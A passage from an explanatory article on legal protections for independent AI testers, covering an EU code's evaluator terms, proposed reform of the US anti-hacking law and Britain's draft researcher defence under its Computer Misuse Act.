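These are good terms, close to what the 2024 open letter sought, but they cover only evaluators a company has chosen under the code. Someone who starts testing without applying isn't covered, and the code lets the company write the selection criteria. The work must also concern systemic risks, chiefly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Dana, the imaginary student who compares scam emails in three languages, might argue that scams are manipulation,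 but an artist testing for copied film stills couldn't make that argument.

Evaluators also have little power to enforce the code. The Commission supervises developers, and its powers to fine them were due to begin in August 2026. An evaluator who lost her account could complain to the Commission, but the code gives her no right of appeal and no obvious right to compensation. Meta declined to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promise to evaluators.

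### Reforming the hacking laws

Changing anti-hacking law would help testers whom the CFAA still threatens, such as one who returns after a ban to finish a study of racial bias. In the United States, the clearest proposals come from researchers. In a June 2024 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre proposed that Congress create bug bounties for flaws in AI models and a channel for disclosing them, "a kind of help-line", in addition to a safe harbor. The proposal has no bill number or legislative text.

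*Policy Pulse*, a weekly newsletter on researcher protection, covers reform in Britain in its issues from late June and early September 2026 but reports no American bill to amend the CFAA for researchers. This is limited evidence, since a bill could be pending without attracting notice in those weeks. The September issue does discuss a federal AI bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is in place. The newsletter warns that past bills aimed at dangerous capabilities have also applied to the tools researchers use to find flaws.

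The White House has focused on government testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models for up to 30 days before release, but it did nothing to protect independent testers. According to *Policy Pulse*, officials later told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had completed more than 40 evaluations, to stop publishing its findings. If that account is right, the public now depends more on what independent testers publish.

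Britain has come closer to legislating. Its Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorized access a crime, and security researchers have long asked for a defence. The government has drafted one into its National Security Bill, but as of June 2026 it covered only scanning, and only by British nationals who hold a professional charter from the UK Cyber Security Council. The draft would exclude bug bounty hunters and independent researchers. An analysis presented at the CyberUK conference estimated that about 300 of 69,600 security professionals (0.4%) would qualify.

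Members of the House of Lords from several parties have proposed an amendment to a separate cybersecurity bill that would require the government to report within 12 months on whether good-faith researchers need a statutory defence, taking into account how other countries handle the problem. The committee did not reach it in two sittings in early September 2026, and one more was due on 9 September. Even if the amendment passed, Parliament would still have to decide after the report whether to legislate.

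Both British proposals are about people who probe computer systems. A tester who jailbreaks a chatbot through her own account isn't scanning a network, and her access is authorized until the company withdraws it. The draft defence would not protect her if she logged in again after a ban, because that isn't scanning either.
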